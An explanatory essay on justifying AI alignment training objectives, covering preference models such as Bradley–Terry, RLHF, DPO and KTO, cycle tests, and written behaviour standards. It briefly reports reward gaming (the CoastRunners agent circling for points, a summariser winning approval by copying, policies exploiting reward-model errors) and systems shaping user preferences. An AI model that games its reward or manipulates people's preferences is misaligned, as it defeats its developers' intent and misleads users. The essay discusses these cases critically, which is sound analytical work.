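# How to Justify a Training Objective for AI Alignment

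## Training objectives and what a justification must connect

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers as it adjusts a model, usually a loss, which training lowers. In AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, developers choose an objective in the hope that a model which does well on it will also behave the way they want. But a model can easily do well on the objective without behaving that way. Language models first learn to predict the next word of web text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. So developers train the models again, on objectives built from human judgments. Researchers defend these newer objectives with anything from theorems to test scores,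 and it isn't always obvious which part of the developers' hope a given defence supports.

### One prompt, two answers

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a class on preference data, shows two responses to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, both from February 2025. One poem is in rhymed couplets. The other is looser, plays on the goldfish's three-second memory, and has the fish looking forward to fresh flakes. There is no correct poem to compare them with, but people can still say which they prefer, and most would find that easier than writing a good one.

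Suppose someone picks the rhymed poem. The dataset then records the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is (early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the rating to chosen and rejected before training. The reason for the choice is also lost, so a person who loves rhyme leaves the same record as a person who just clicked the answer on the left.

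Training changes the model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ for any prompt $x$. Training on the goldfish comparison should shift some probability towards poems like the chosen one. The objective determines how much probability shifts and which answers lose it.

### From choices to scores

The usual first step is to turn people's choices into scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) later applied the method to text.

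In both cases the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and they needed an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

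Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Here a gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

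Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add ten points to both goldfish poems and the loss does not move.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates for some pairs of answers determine the rates for others, which is a much stronger assumption than that better answers win more often. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example with three answers. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a 70% chance is odds of about 2.33 to 1, and the odds multiply under the model, which gives 3.5 to 1, or 77.8%. Annotators who preferred A to C only 65% of the time would still rank the three answers consistently, but their preferences would not fit the model.

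*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the same restriction in terms of log-odds. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. If the annotators' real log-odds don't sum to zero, no assignment of scores can reproduce them, so a larger network will not help.

How closely real annotators follow the formula is an empirical question, and researchers have adjusted the formula from the start. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. With that change, the better clip has at most a 95% chance of being chosen, however large the gap in score.

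### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the second stage trains the policy to write high-scoring answers. The two stages together are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The second-stage objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

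Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for penalizing divergence from the reference policy: a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. People typically compared answers from something close to the reference policy, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar answers. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason. In their style experiments, the labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.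 Part of what they wanted from the model was therefore expressed only in the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the proof, which takes only a few lines. Put the penalty inside the average and divide by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

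Now define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of this candidate, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

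The goldfish poems show the effect of $\beta$. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the rhymed poem, so that its score is higher by $\log 1.5$, about 0.41, and the reference policy writes the two poems equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the rhymed poem 1.5 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes it $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as often, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The developer chooses $\beta$, and the comparisons in the dataset don't determine its value. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a two-dimensional example to illustrate how, as the penalty's strength approaches zero, the policy concentrates on reward and loses the structure of the data it started from.

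### Direct preference optimization

Reaching $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning is laborious, since the model has to keep generating fresh answers throughout. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms of the expression for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

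Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their scores, so it cancels. What remains is the chance of each choice, written in terms of policies alone. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

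$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each training step raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. The score $s_\theta$, which is computed from the policy itself, replaces a separate reward model, but the method still relies fully on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

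Many later methods are closer to DPO than their derivations suggest, so a new derivation may be a second argument for an existing loss. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compared 33 preference methods and found that nine others reduce to the same form as DPO, meaning they lead to the same orderings and optimal decisions. Four of the nine, including SPPO and Nash-MD, come from game theory.

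### The chain from intention to use

None of this algebra mentions what anyone wanted the model to do. To justify an objective, someone has to connect that to the model's eventual behaviour, and the connection runs through seven things:

intended behaviour → people's judgments → recorded labels → loss → minimiser of the loss → trained model → behaviour in use

In RLHF the middle of the chain runs twice, once for the reward model and once for the policy. DPO goes through it once.

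InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI, illustrates these links. It was meant to follow the user's intention, including unstated wishes such as not being misled. About 40 contractors provided the judgments. They had to infer the user's intention from the prompt, and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor's reading might differ from what the user meant. The researchers put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

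In an earlier project, this first link failed badly while the rest of the chain held. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, telling labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Training had fitted the model to the labelers' preferences, but the researchers concluded that the labelers were evaluating something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn, possibly because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

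Recording a judgment as a label loses information. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeler to keep costs down, so a typical label records one opinion that a colleague might well have disagreed with. The next link is the developer's choice of a loss and a value of $\beta$. The link after that is a mathematical result that, given the loss and enough data, some reward function or policy minimises it.

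The trained model differs from that minimiser. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the exact solution above assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, which a network with a limited number of parameters cannot do. Optimisation can also stop short of the best achievable policy. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that policy directly in an experiment where they knew the true reward. After two million training samples, the number in their main runs, the trained policy was still significantly worse, and longer training closed most of the gap.

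People then use the model on prompts for which nobody compared answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. Outsiders can seldom trace such behaviour back to the instructions that annotators received, and Lambert describes the step from data to behaviour as largely unaudited across the industry.

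Researchers offer five main kinds of support for an objective, each for a different link in the justification. Statistical models of annotators, such as Bradley–Terry, concern the link from judgments to labels, since they describe how a person's view of two answers becomes a recorded choice. Derivations from axioms concern the link from labels to loss. Zhang and Ranganath, for example, set two conditions for evaluating a model on preference data and prove that only forms of win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, meet both. Consistency proofs concern the link from loss to minimiser, since they take the loss as given and identify what minimises it on unlimited data. Regret bounds concern the link from minimiser to trained model, since they limit how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy in the comparison. Measured win rates concern the last link, where a judge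 compares the trained model's answers with a fixed competitor's. Labelers, for example, preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

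## Stating the intended behaviour before choosing a loss

A justification has to start from a statement of what the developers want, and that statement can't mention the labels or the loss. Ziegler and colleagues could call their copying summariser a failure only because they had some idea of a good summary that didn't depend on their labelers' choices. If they had defined a good summary as whichever one the labelers picked, the same model would have counted as a success. Similarly, if developers define the intended behaviour as whatever minimises the loss, then every loss is the right one. They should also write the statement first, because if they write it after seeing the model's answers, they will be tempted to describe those answers.

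Designers still need to state the intended behaviour when the model will learn from data what people value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers several ways to do that, such as having the model imitate a moral expert or infer a reward function from the behaviour of many people. Somebody still has to choose the expert or decide whose behaviour belongs in the data. People's choices can also be mistaken, and collecting more of them doesn't fix that.

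*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers show what users would enjoy, but they could mislead developers who want to know whether the model ought to generate the stories, because the law and the copyright holders matter too. The dataset doesn't show which question the developers meant to answer.

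### What "intended" could mean

Almost nobody wants a model to follow instructions completely literally. Gabriel's examples of the problem are King Midas and an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners but went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A model that did what the person meant could avoid such failures, but people sometimes intend something harmful or misinformed, and a fast, autonomous system will encounter situations in which nobody has formed an intention. Developers then need another standard for the model's behaviour, and there are four main candidates.

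One option is to have the model follow what people choose. Choices are easy to observe, economists have studied them for a long time, and a model that tracks them can respond as events unfold. But it's unclear why a choice should have any authority over what a model ought to do. People choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction. People who have had few opportunities may also ask for less than they deserve, because they have adapted to having little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that someone can click on a link without benefiting from it. Gabriel adds the practical problem that observed choices give developers little information about rare situations such as emergencies.

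Another candidate is what people would choose after careful thought and with full information. For example, someone might buy St John's wort for low mood without knowing that it can make the contraceptive pill less effective. They probably wouldn't have bought it if they had known. The main strength of this standard is that it corrects such mistakes while still following the person's own aims. But nobody can observe what a fully informed version of the person would choose. Developers have to construct it, so some of their own views about good reasoning get into the answer. Full information doesn't rule out malice either, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a harder case, in which people change what they value without learning anything that makes the new values more correct. Someone might take up an art form in order to come to appreciate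 it. Full information doesn't pick out a single preference in that case, because the person has one preference before the change and another after it.

Developers could instead aim at people's interests, meaning what is actually good for them. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. A model that served these interests wouldn't help its user with self-harm. The main difficulty is that someone's interests don't determine what they are entitled to. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but a model still shouldn't help with it. One person's interests can also conflict. For example, a patient who refuses a treatment that would help is exercising autonomy at the expense of health.

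The remaining candidate is a written standard. Gabriel favours principles because they can combine the other options, for instance by letting people direct the model as they wish unless this would harm someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a narrower standard, specific to the role the system plays. For a general assistant, this would include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refusing to harm other people directly.

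Their best argument for this is that developers already do something like it. Annotators who answer the question "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?" are judging the responses against a criterion, and might personally have enjoyed a response they rated lower. On this view, preference data are evidence, good or bad, about a standard, and the standard can stay the same for every user while the model learns what each user wants. The weak point is that someone needs the authority to write the standard, and people disagree about what should be in it.

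A written standard can draw on the other three. For example, it can require a model to follow informed preferences in most cases and protect interests in emergencies. Its advantage in a justification is mostly practical. Other people can read it and check that it existed before the labels did, though that doesn't make its contents right.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being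 truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. The Spec mixes the candidates above, since faithfulness to human intent is about what people mean, while harm minimisation and care are closer to their interests.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), relaying Reuters. This is a good sign for the standard, because a company's models would all pass a standard that only described what they already do.

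It is hard to decide how specific a statement of intended behaviour should be. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic published its first constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. Broad values cover more situations, but people can disagree about what they imply. Worked examples help resolve those disagreements only if the examples are difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't show which consideration should take priority when they conflict.

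The standards also change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision of the Spec that clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one about eating socks that InstructGPT had theorised about. Another version followed ten weeks later, in October. A justification should therefore name a dated version of the Spec, so that readers know which standard the objective was supposed to serve.

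Microsoft has drafted a standard for its AI models before the training it is meant to guide. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft from September 2026, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which centres on keeping humans in control. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation and intends to use it in developing models from 2027. A justification should follow this order, because developers can't have fitted the document to labels that don't exist yet.

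Annotators may never read any of these documents, though. They work from separate labelling instructions, which Lambert says labs normally keep private. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Anyone judging the first link in the chain needs both the standard and the labelling instructions, to check whether they match.

### When the system changes what people want

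*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people's preferences change while a model is learning them, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if their initial preference was weak, so even asking for a comparison may change the preference being measured. The paper also cites research in which recommender systems narrowed what users selected without making them more satisfied overall. If a system helps produce the preferences it then satisfies, high satisfaction is weak evidence that it is serving its users.

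Kanwal and Tran summarise a formal model by Micah Carroll and colleagues in which the reward function depends on the person's current preferences, and the system's actions can change those preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed. Suppose an assistant could coax a reluctant user into taking up running. The user now scores this at −1, compared with 0 for being left alone, but the keen runner they would become scores it at +5. Whether the assistant should do it depends entirely on which version of the user does the scoring, and existing methods implicitly make different choices. Learning from demonstrations favours the earlier preferences, while RLHF favours the judgments people make after the interaction.

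Carroll and colleagues tried a cautious rule that allows an action only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. The rule forbids the coaxing, because the present user scores it below zero. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

Developers still need a fixed standard, and all of this arguably makes one more necessary. Suppose users approve of 60% of an assistant's answers in the first month and 90% in the sixth. Either the answers improved or the users changed. To find out which, developers could show unlabelled answers from both months to people who have never used the assistant. If these people rate both sets equally, the users probably changed. To judge whether that change was bad, developers need a standard that didn't change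 with the users.

Kanwal and Tran let a person's preferences change but limit how the system may change them. One limit caps the conflict that builds up between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another caps how much the person, looking back at the end, would regret what happened. A system could satisfy the second limit by talking the person into approving, so they also want limits on manipulation. Together, these limits are a standard for how people change. The standard needn't be permanent, but it has to stay fixed while a system is tested against it. It is hard to decide which influence is legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to draw that line. A developer still has to draw it somewhere, in writing, and should expect others to dispute it.

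### Turning an intention into a test

A company building an assistant to answer the public's medical questions might start with this statement: *The assistant tells people what is true and how certain it is. It leaves choices between reasonable options to them. When delay could cause serious harm, it tells them to get urgent care before anything else.* The statement combines two of the candidates without mentioning ratings. The assistant protects people's interests in an emergency and otherwise helps them make an informed choice.

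The company should then have clinicians write cases that the objective must get right, along with what a correct answer must contain, without seeing the labels or the model's answers. Some cases will be easy to judge. Someone with crushing chest pain and a cold sweat asks which antacid to take, and the assistant must tell them to call an ambulance. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and the assistant must find out the child's weight and the strength of the syrup before giving a number. In other cases, parts of the statement should conflict. For example, a man who dislikes the side effects of his antidepressant says he will stop taking it tonight. The decision is his, but stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, so the clinicians have to decide how firmly the assistant should urge him to talk to his prescriber first.

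Next come cases where approval and intention are likely to come apart. For each one the company writes a pair of answers:

| Question | Answer likely to win approval | Answer the statement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which antibiotic will clear my cold fastest? | Names an antibiotic | Explains that antibiotics don't work on colds and suggests ways to ease the symptoms |
| My mole has changed shape. It's nothing, right? | Agrees that it is probably nothing | Says that it may be harmless but that a doctor should examine it soon |
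| Is this operation safe? | "90 out of 100 patients survive" | Gives both figures, 90 survive and 10 die, and what to expect without the operation |

The last row relies on a classic finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran recount. People view a treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical. The middle column is a guess, which the company can check by asking ordinary annotators to compare the pairs. If they reliably pick the required answer for a pair, that pair belongs with the cases in the first list.

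Finally, the company writes down, before training, what result would count against the objective. A wrong answer from the finished model isn't enough, because the fault might lie in the training. What matters is which answer the objective itself favours, and for RLHF the formula for the optimal policy gives this directly:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{required})}{\pi^*(\text{pleasing})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{required})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{pleasing})}\; e^{\,(r_{\text{required}} - r_{\text{pleasing}})/\beta}$$

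Suppose the reward model gets the antibiotic pair right and scores the required answer one point higher, but the reference policy gives the pleasing answer nine times as often. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the pleasing answer about 3.3 times as often as the required one. The required answer becomes more common only when $\beta$ is below about 0.46. So a correct ranking isn't enough, and the company should calculate the optimal policy's ratio for every pair. If the optimal policy gives the pleasing answer more often, the objective has failed on that pair before anyone trains the policy. If it gives the required answer more often and the trained model still gives the pleasing one, the problem is in a later step. DPO has no separate reward model to check, so the company could instead check whether the share of pleasing answers rises as the loss falls.

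The finished model needs a threshold too, and small test sets provide weaker evidence than they appear to. A model that mishandles 10% of emergencies has a 12% chance of getting through 20 independent emergency prompts without an error. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 such prompts and no errors.

The company may still discover that its statement was wrong, perhaps because a clinician points out a case nobody had considered. It can revise the statement, but it should record that the objective failed the old version and write new cases for the new one. Otherwise it could justify any objective by editing the statement until the two match.

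## Choosing and testing a model of the annotators

Suppose the company with the medical assistant shows 100 people two answers to the same question, and 60 of them pick the first. The first answer might be slightly better, it might be much better in a way that most people missed, or the 60 might care about something that the other 40 don't. The votes would be the same in each case, so the company has to assume something about how people choose in order to turn votes into scores.

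A generative model of annotators, such as Bradley–Terry, expresses an assumption about how annotators choose as a formula that takes the options' scores and gives the probability of each possible choice. Every method that learns a reward, including DPO, contains such a formula because it has to infer scores from clicks. Developers who never consider which model to use still adopt the one built into their loss.

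The assumption is easier to see with feedback other than comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) discusses a person who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves would obey this instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have said so. The robot can therefore infer that it should go somewhere while avoiding the water. This inference depends on a guess about what else the person could have said. If the guess is wrong, the robot can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

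### Noisily rational choice

Jeon and colleagues use one formula for all these kinds of feedback. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and picks better options more often:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{k\,r(c')}}$$

The number $k$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $k = 0$ they choose at random, and when $k$ is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options, the formula is Bradley–Terry with every score multiplied by $k$. For the robot, $C$ contains the other instructions the person might have given.

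Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available, and otherwise assuming as little as possible. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that annotators behave this way.

The model's weakest assumption is that $k$ is the same for every annotator and every pair of answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most reliable person's $k$ was six times the least reliable person's. $k$ presumably varies between pairs of answers too, since some flaws are obvious and others take an hour to find. Xing therefore gives each pair its own $k$ to represent how much of the real difference annotators notice. If $k$ varies between pairs,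 the fitted scores can come out in the wrong order, whereas a constant $k$ harmlessly rescales them.

### Prospect theory and KTO

Noisily rational choice treats people's mistakes as random. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, treats some of them as systematic. People judge an outcome $z$ against a reference point $z_0$, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. From experiments with monetary gambles, Kahneman and Tversky estimated the value that a typical person places on an outcome:

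$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

By this formula, it takes a gain of about $250 to make up for a loss of $100.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training objective from this idea. KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, doesn't need pairs. Annotators mark single answers as good or bad, and training raises the average of

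$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y) - z_0\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0 - s_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the same score as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so it measures how far the policy has moved overall. An answer counts as a gain only if its score exceeds $z_0$.

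This objective keeps little of the original psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with a logistic curve because it made training unstable. By default they also set $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to 1, which removes the loss aversion. When they weighted bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, close to Kahneman and Tversky's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics problems. The coding score rose slightly.

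The default version of KTO worked well, solving 53.5% of the mathematics problems, against 40.0% for DPO on the same data. But a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure how annotators judge answers, and people may not judge answers the way they judge bets. Ethayarajh and colleagues also matched DPO on all but their largest model with a simpler loss that gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. So a good benchmark result is weak evidence for any particular theory of the annotators. The researchers don't claim otherwise. They call such losses "human-aware" by analogy with software designed around the limits of its hardware.

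*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* argues that KTO handles disagreement better than DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference policy writes B twice as often as A. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimal policy still writes B 1.33 times as often as A, whereas KTO's updates push the policy towards A. The theorem is correct, but it compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also pushes the policy towards A, since it lowers the ratio of B to A from 2 to 1.33.

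### Preferences without scores

A general preference model drops the scores and learns the probability of each choice directly. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines this probability as the fraction of annotators who think one answer is better than the other. A general model has many more numbers to learn than Bradley–Terry does. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, which Bradley–Terry describes with $n-1$ free parameters. For 32 items, that is 496 probabilities compared with 31 parameters.

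In return, the model can represent preferences that go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. There may be no best answer in that case, so training needs a different goal. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) both describe the usual replacement, the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to write the answer that people prefer. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adds a KL penalty for both players.

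According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the two goals can differ even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. For example, one policy's answers might always score 1, while another's score 0 in 80% of cases and 10 in the rest. The second policy has twice the average reward, but people would prefer the first policy's answer 58% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether a 10-point gap matters ten times as much to people as a 1-point gap, or whether the scores are only a convenient way to describe how often people choose one answer over another.

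General preference models avoid one assumption about annotators, but they don't correct their mistakes. If most people miss a subtle error, the model learns that they prefer the answer containing it. Xing points out that Nash learning can estimate the observed preferences, including cycles, without revealing what people would prefer if they noticed everything relevant.

### The cycle test

Developers can check whether Bradley–Terry can fit their annotators by extending the condition on three answers to loops of any length. Xing proves that, for answers to one prompt, scores that reproduce all the choice probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. The proof assumes that a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other and that no choice has a probability of 0 or 1.

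If the log-odds are differences of scores, they sum to zero around any loop, because each score is added once and subtracted once. To prove the converse, we choose any answer and set its score to zero. We then score each remaining answer by adding up the log-odds along some chain of comparisons from it to the chosen one. Two chains from the same answer form a loop, and because the loop sums to zero, both chains give the same score.

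Take the annotators from the earlier example, who prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C only 65% of the time. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives

$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} + \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} + \log\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.405 + 0.847 - 0.619 \approx 0.63$$

The sum isn't zero, so the annotators fail the test, and replacing the logistic curve with another wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues explain that the standard models based on score differences all require strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, which is 70% here. If the annotators had preferred A to C 75% of the time, they would still have failed the log-odds test, but another curve might have fitted their choices.

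Wills and colleagues turn the sum into a measure for a whole population of prompts and answers, which they call triangle-curl. Write $\ell(y,y')$ for the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell(y_1,y_2) + \ell(y_2,y_3) + \ell(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big]$$

where the average runs over prompts and over three answers drawn independently from the distribution that supplies answers for comparison. Squaring prevents positive and negative sums from cancelling. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

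It also limits how well any scores can do. Even with a network of unlimited size, the best achievable loss may exceed a perfect predictor's loss by up to $\mathcal{I}/24$. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. These bounds aren't tight. With $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound is 25 times the lower one. A policy class that can't represent the right scores adds a separate error.

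Wills and colleagues leave a practical way of estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it from ordinary preference data would be hard. Most InstructGPT comparisons, for example, had a single labeler, and one vote gives almost no information about log-odds. A company could instead run a dedicated experiment, which would need about 260 votes on each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.63 above at the usual 5% significance level.

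Nobody can give 260 independent votes on the same pair of answers, so the company has to pool votes from many people, and pooling can create cycles by itself. Suppose three annotators have firm opinions. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Bradley–Terry can fit each annotator arbitrarily closely. But two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, so the pooled log-odds sum to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same pooled preferences to show that a group can fail the test even though each member would pass. A failed test means that no single set of scores fits the group, though each annotator may still be consistent.

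Dong and colleagues add that a reward model can hide these cycles. If its internal representation treats A and C as the same answer, it has to give them the same score, and the cycle disappears. A finer representation separates the answers and exposes the cycle. In their experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. This isn't a reason to prefer coarse reward models, because a finer representation can always copy the scores of a coarser one, so its best possible fit to the same preferences can't be worse. Any rise in total error must come from how the researchers restricted or fitted the scores.

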